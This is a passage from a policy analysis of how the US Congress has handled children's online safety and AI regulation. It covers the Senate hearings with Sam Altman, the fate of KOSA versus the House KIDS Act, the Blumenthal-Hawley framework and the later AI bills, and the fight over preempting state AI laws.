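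Growth figures also leave out those who lost. In 2023 Klobuchar cited a Northwestern University prediction that by 2025 the United States would have lost a third of the newspapers it had two decades earlier. Altman agreed that "round one of the internet" had not been great for the national media. Blackburn reminded him that Napster, an early music file-sharing service, had cost artists a lot of money. The light touch may still have been right overall, but the people it harmed often did not share in the gains.

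Moreno's questions in 2025 show how a supporter of light regulation might accept part of the social media comparison. He asked Altman whether, from the 1990s through the 2000s, the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman replied. Moreno said he did not want to over-regulate AI, but the country could not repeat the mistakes of the social media era, when children were harmed. He wanted companies and senators to agree on a framework early.

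How much social media harmed children is disputed, and the answer depends on the kind of harm. Some cases have a fairly clear cause. Klobuchar said at the 2025 hearing that more than 20 young people had killed themselves in a single year because they feared exposure through intimate images, whether real or made with AI. Such cases usually involve a perpetrator, a threat and a service that carried it. The same is true of much of the exploitation, bullying and drug dealing that Durbin listed.

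Hawley's larger claim, that social media gave the country a mental health crisis, is harder to prove. Depression may lead teenagers to spend more time online, so a correlation between the two does not show that heavy use causes depression. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Researchers still disagree about how strong the link is among adolescents in general and how much of it is causal. The senators' case is therefore strongest on specific abuses that platforms failed to stop, and defenders of light-touch regulation do not rebut that case by casting doubt on the wider crisis.

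### Rules written too early

Kennedy's objection was about Congress itself. He asked the May 2023 witnesses to assume that many members did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating it, and also that some part of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone. He then demanded specific reforms in plain English. Montgomery began with transparency and governance, and Kennedy interrupted to ask who would govern and what the rules would be. When Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, Kennedy called it a good suggestion but was not sure he agreed with it.

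The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2023), a trade group for technology companies, argued that a single AI regulator could not understand all the sectors in which people would use AI, and that existing agencies should hire AI experts instead. But an agency with new experts may still lack the legal powers it needs, as Coons had told Montgomery.

Altman's warnings about China and small firms, and Marcus's about regulatory capture, were partly about competition. Blumenthal took that concern seriously. He told the witnesses that rules could help big companies grow and shut out newer ones, and he listed social media, airlines and car makers among the industries where consolidation had reduced competition.

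Blumenthal and Booker drew a different conclusion from the same danger, because they thought companies could become entrenched without help from regulators. Booker asked what would happen if the companies that already controlled so much of people's lives came to dominate AI "as they did before". He also said most industries had resisted even reasonable rules, such as seat-belt laws. The same argument applies to designs, as in Marcus's remark about social media decisions that got locked in, because a product is far harder to change once it has hundreds of millions of users and a business built around it.

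Altman told Booker that AI was already spreading opportunity, since many small companies were building products on OpenAI's models. Booker was not convinced. By Altman's own account, few companies could build the most advanced models, so the small firms he praised depend on a handful of suppliers. An active market in applications can therefore exist alongside the concentration that Booker feared.

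By waiting to pass a national privacy law, Congress left much of the rule-writing to Europe. Smith told the 2025 hearing that the United States had never adopted such a law, while Europe had done so twice, and that most American companies of any size now applied European rules at home because it was more efficient. He thought the United States had to do something if it wanted to influence other countries' AI rules, but he also warned against acting before technical standards had developed.

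Altman had a partial answer to Kennedy's problem of ignorance. He told Coons that OpenAI released its systems while they were still fairly weak so that people and institutions could learn what they did and what regulation they needed. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would not go well. Early release is a sensible way to learn, but it lets a product become established before anyone has written the rules. Marcus suggested that a company could first release a system to one million or ten million people, then find and fix the problems before it reached 100 million.

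That opportunity has passed for ChatGPT as a product. Altman said in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used it each week, and the number had more than doubled by October 2026. Congress could still require staged releases of new models, but it would be imposing them on a company with a very large following and a growing advertising business.

### How Altman's position changed

Altman asked for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later, Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong described the hearing as a notable shift in stance for some industry leaders, including Altman.

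Altman now said he was nervous about standards "being set too early". He wanted the industry to work them out first, and then a government body could adopt them. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said he didn't think it was necessary but that it could be helpful. As a warning, he described a joke inside OpenAI about announcing a great new feature that was not available in the European Union, where models had to go through a long process before release. He preferred a single, light federal framework over separate rules in 50 states.

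Altman still supported some regulation. When Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good," but said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He told Klobuchar that regulation based on risk made sense. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked only about voluntary evaluations, Altman said outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's safety process.

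Altman had already shown some of this caution in 2023, when he warned about China and small firms and wanted licences only for much more powerful systems. Cruz's question was also loaded. But a licence required before a company releases a model is a form of prior approval, so the two positions are hard to reconcile. In 2025, Altman told Schatz that passengers want to trust that an aeroplane is safe, not test it themselves. This comparison did not help him, because passengers can trust aeroplanes partly because regulators certify them before airlines may fly them.

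Altman's change of mind affects the argument about timing, though it doesn't show that licensing was a good idea, and he may have had good reasons for changing his mind. In 2023 Durbin could not recall large companies ever having come to the Senate to plead for regulation. Blumenthal believed the witnesses were sincere, but he had also seen many industries that favoured rules in general and disliked every actual rule. If companies are most willing to accept regulation while their products are new, Congress loses some of their cooperation by waiting.

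At the 2025 hearing, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued more directly against waiting to regulate. He said that Altman had recently opposed writing privacy rules for AI in advance and had wanted the government to respond quickly as problems emerged. Markey answered that biased algorithms were already making Black and Latino families less likely to get a mortgage and people with disabilities less likely to be recommended for a job. Altman agreed that algorithms could discriminate. Kennedy's worry about regulating what Congress does not understand applies less here, because lawmakers have long experience with discrimination in lending and hiring.

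## What Congress has done since on children's online safety and on AI

Blumenthal was already trying to repair the mistake on social media when he warned in 2023 against repeating it. He and Blackburn had introduced KOSA more than a year earlier, in February 2022, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The Senate has passed KOSA once, with only three votes against, but almost five years after its introduction it is still not law.

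### What KOSA would require

The main provision of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as introduced in May 2025, is a duty of care. A platform would have to take reasonable care in designing its features to prevent or reduce certain harms to users under 17, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, sexual exploitation, severe harassment, drug sales and compulsive use of the platform. A design feature is anything that encourages minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more. The bill's examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and filters that alter a person's appearance.

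The duty applies only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it. Depression and anxiety count only if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use. A platform also does not have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something. If a 14-year-old looked up extreme diets, the company would probably not be at fault for showing her the results, but it might be if its recommendation system then kept sending her more.

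The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce all of this part of the bill. State attorneys general could not sue over the duty of care, but they could sue over other requirements, such as protective default settings and tools for parents. The 2025 text gives families no right to sue and leaves Section 230 unchanged.

Blumenthal had told the subcommittee that a duty of care fits well with a private right of action, but his own bill, KOSA, includes only the duty of care. The mother in Graham's example could not use it to sue the company. KOSA addresses Ossoff's complaint about designs that maximise engagement much better than it addresses Graham's complaint about legal immunity.

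KOSA would also do little about chatbots. The 2025 text covers online video games, messaging applications, video streaming services and "online platforms", which it defines as services that mainly provide a community forum for content from users. A chatbot that one person uses alone does not obviously fit any of these. Altman's distinction between ChatGPT and social media therefore matters in practice, because Congress could pass its main social media bill without covering most conversations with AI.

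### The Senate's vote and the House's alternative

The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, in a package with COPPA 2.0, a children's privacy bill. House leaders did not take it up. Speaker Mike Johnson said in December 2024 that lawmakers had to be sure the duty of care did not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

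Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2025 with the support of both parties' Senate leaders. They added a clause to stop the government from enforcing the duty based on users' constitutionally protected speech, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. This did not persuade the House leadership, which wrote its own version and included it in a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act.

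The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, clearing by 11 votes the two-thirds majority required under the fast procedure it used. Instead of imposing a duty of care, the House bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms, which leaves out eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. Blackburn called the bill "toothless".

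The comparison in the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) shows that the House bill also requires platforms to let minors limit features that encourage compulsive use. It adds controls on private messaging that the Senate bill does not explicitly require, and an annual independent audit. State attorneys general could enforce all of these requirements. But a company could meet them without examining whether its recommendation system makes eating disorders worse, which the Senate bill's duty of care would require it to do.

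The bills' effect on lawsuits is also in dispute. Cantwell said the House bill would let social media companies get cases thrown out of court, including ones they had recently lost in New Mexico and California, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's reading does not support her claim, since the bill would leave state contract, tort and product liability law in place. The bill would also let states pass stricter rules. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, called it "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could even adopt their own duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

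On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote an amended KOSA that kept the duty of care. That is the latest confirmed step, though Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported that the two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn. The chambers had already moved closer on other points, with House negotiators dropping their plan to override stricter state laws and agreeing that a platform should answer for what it ought to know about a user's age as well as what it actually knows.

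This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Like any other bill, KOSA and the KIDS Act will each lapse unless both chambers have passed it in the same form by then. Supporters would have to reintroduce a lapsed bill, and the votes of 2024 and 2026 would not carry over. House Republican leaders have been the main obstacle to the duty of care, but a Democratic majority would not necessarily adopt it, because Pallone and other House Democrats accepted a bill without one.

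### Censorship or product design

Opponents of KOSA argue that a duty to prevent harm from a platform's design soon becomes a duty to suppress speech. A company cannot easily tell which posts about food will worsen a teenager's eating disorder, so it may remove helpful ones too to avoid large fines. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the bill would let the government "create incentives for censorship". Opponents also expect companies to remove educational material about being gay.

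Members of both parties share this worry. Ed Markey, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said after the August vote that people could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ young people. He added in his office's *Markey statement on Commerce Committee markup of KOSA* (2026) that he was more concerned because the FTC under President Trump was already targeting transgender children.

Blumenthal replies that the bill regulates products. The reporter Lauren Feiner wrote that during a Senate debate on KOSA, he said there was no censorship in it, "None. Zero," and compared it to requiring seat belts in an unsafe car. The sponsors can also point to the clause that forbids enforcement based on users' viewpoints.

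The seat-belt comparison works well for autoplay or late-night notifications, which a company can switch off without judging what anyone has posted. It works less well for recommendation systems, which choose between pieces of speech. Whether a recommended video harms a girl with an eating disorder depends largely on its content. The viewpoint clause would restrain the FTC, but it would not stop a cautious company from removing lawful posts. A narrower duty covering only features such as endless scrolling would avoid much of this problem but miss some of the harm that the parents who campaign for KOSA describe.

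Both sides also argue about age checks. The Senate and House bills each state that they do not require age verification. The Congressional Research Service expects some companies would use it anyway to make sure they comply, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation makes the same point about the House bill. The critics are probably right about the practical effect, because a company that must protect users it should know are minors has a good reason to find out which users are minors.

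### What became of the framework

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework does not appear to have become a bill in its own right. On 17 September 2024, a year after announcing it, Blumenthal still called it a "draft framework" at a hearing with former employees of AI companies and invited the witnesses to improve it.

He also returned to the social media comparison at that hearing. He feared that Congress would again do "too little too late", but the lesson he drew was "don't trust big tech". According to the transcript by Tech Policy Press, he recalled Altman assuring him in his office that there would be safeguards, and said that companies were now cutting corners. He complained that they always favoured regulation, "just not that regulation". In 2023 he had mostly blamed Congress for being slow. Now he also warned it against delaying because of a company's promise to handle the problem itself.

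Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar argument to the subcommittee. Companies often said it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was immature. She replied that, for the same reason, they could not assure anyone that their systems were safe. Her argument is stronger because it does not rely on social media, although it supports detailed rules about how to build a safe system less well than it supports testing and disclosure. Toner asked for modest measures of the latter kind, including transparency requirements, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

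Blumenthal cited KOSA's 91–3 Senate vote and hoped the AI proposals would attract the same overwhelming support. The vote showed that senators of both parties would support regulating technology companies, but the bill died in the House a few months later.

In 2025 the senators took up parts of the framework separately:

- Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September, is the closest to licensing. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill identifies these systems by the computing power used to train them, the measure that Altman had called the easiest.
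- The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced the same month, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. This is the right of action that Hawley had asked for in May 2023.
- Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act followed in October. It would bar companies from offering minors AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. It would also require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and tell them that they are not talking to a person.

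Each bill is more definite than the corresponding part of the framework. The GUARD Act, for instance, names a product and an age, which the framework did not. In the testing bill, at least, the senators also dropped the idea of a new independent agency and gave the work to an existing department, which avoids part of the delay in building a regulator. None of the three bills seems to have become law. In late June 2026, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that Congress was running out of opportunities to pass major AI legislation that year.

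Congress has enacted one narrower law. The Take It Down Act, a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar that President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law enacts one of the prohibitions in the framework, but it regulates the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, not the companies whose models make them.

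A wider AI law now looks most likely on children's use of chatbots. The KIDS Act that the House passed would require parental controls for chatbots, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved three bills on AI and children alongside KOSA in August. Liu (2026) describes the three bills in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor opens an account and require companies to direct suicidal children to crisis services. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies could keep memories of children's conversations. The third bill would commission a study of AI toys.

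Cruz, who blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023, helped write the CHATBOT Act, a fair example of the narrower approach he asked for then. Markey's advertising ban would legally require something OpenAI has so far only promised. But a coalition of civil rights groups pointed out that the package contains no enforceable rules on discrimination or transparency for people of all ages. The package also would not address the dangerous capabilities that the testing bill covers.

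### Whether states may act first

While Congress debated federal rules, some members tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate's version tied a similar restriction to federal broadband funding. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the provision. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

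Citing the history of social media, Blackburn said that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal laws such as KOSA and a national privacy framework. The vote does not show that all 99 senators agreed with her or oppose preemption in principle. Some may have objected to how long the preemption would last, or to putting such a change in a budget bill.

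Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again later in 2025 but failed to get the measure into the annual defence bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can, so the White House continued to seek legislation.

By June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Blackburn. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) described a deal in which Congress would preempt state AI laws in exchange for passing children's safety bills, including the Senate version of KOSA with its duty of care. Axios reported that the plan would affect only some state AI laws and was meeting resistance from lawmakers, advocates and administration officials. POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval*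 reported that the House left AI preemption out of the KIDS Act. Blumenthal, who had worked with Blackburn on KOSA for four years, said the bill's supporters needed to stop the White House "from forming an alliance with Big Tech".

The trade was consistent with what Blackburn had said in 2025, since Congress would pass KOSA before, or at least together with, any limit on the states. But KOSA and state AI laws mostly cover different things. A state law on hiring algorithms or the testing of advanced models has little to do with infinite scrolling, and a family harmed by a chatbot might lose a state remedy without gaining a federal one. How serious this would be depends on which state laws the final text displaced and what federal AI rules came with it.

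Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, so it is a closer precedent for a deal that includes preemption than the years of inaction that followed it. A senator who regrets Section 230 therefore has good reason to be careful about preemption, however quickly Congress acts.

### How quickly Congress has moved

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Section 230 becomes law | |
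| February 2022 | Blumenthal and Blackburn introduce KOSA | 26 years after Section 230 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| May 2023 | The subcommittee questions Altman | 5½ months after ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley announce the framework | Just over 9 months after ChatGPT |
| July 2024 | The Senate passes KOSA | Almost 2½ years after its introduction |
| May 2025 | The Take It Down Act becomes law | Almost 2½ years after ChatGPT |
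| December 2026 | Neither KOSA nor the framework is law | 4 years 10 months after KOSA's introduction and 4 years after ChatGPT |

Counting the 26 years from Section 230 to KOSA overstates Congress's delay on social media, because Section 230 predates social media. It is fairer to count from Facebook's launch in 2004. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first testified before Congress 14 years later, in 2018, while Altman testified less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Even this comparison makes Congress look somewhat quicker on AI than it was, since Cruz had chaired a Senate hearing on AI, with a witness from OpenAI, in November 2016. Still, senators paid attention to chatbots much sooner than they had to social networks, and they had a written plan within the year.

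They have been slower to legislate. The Take It Down Act counts in Congress's favour because it dealt with a specific abuse while the technology was still fairly new. But Congress has passed no law on how social media or AI companies must design and test their products. KOSA's history suggests that early attention would not have been enough to change this. Its sponsors have had public sympathy, a detailed bill and the support of nearly the whole Senate, but the two chambers still disagree about one provision.

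Under the 2025 text, KOSA's duty of care takes effect 18 months after the bill becomes law. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, platforms would not have to comply with the duty until the middle of 2028, more than six years after Blumenthal and Blackburn first proposed KOSA.
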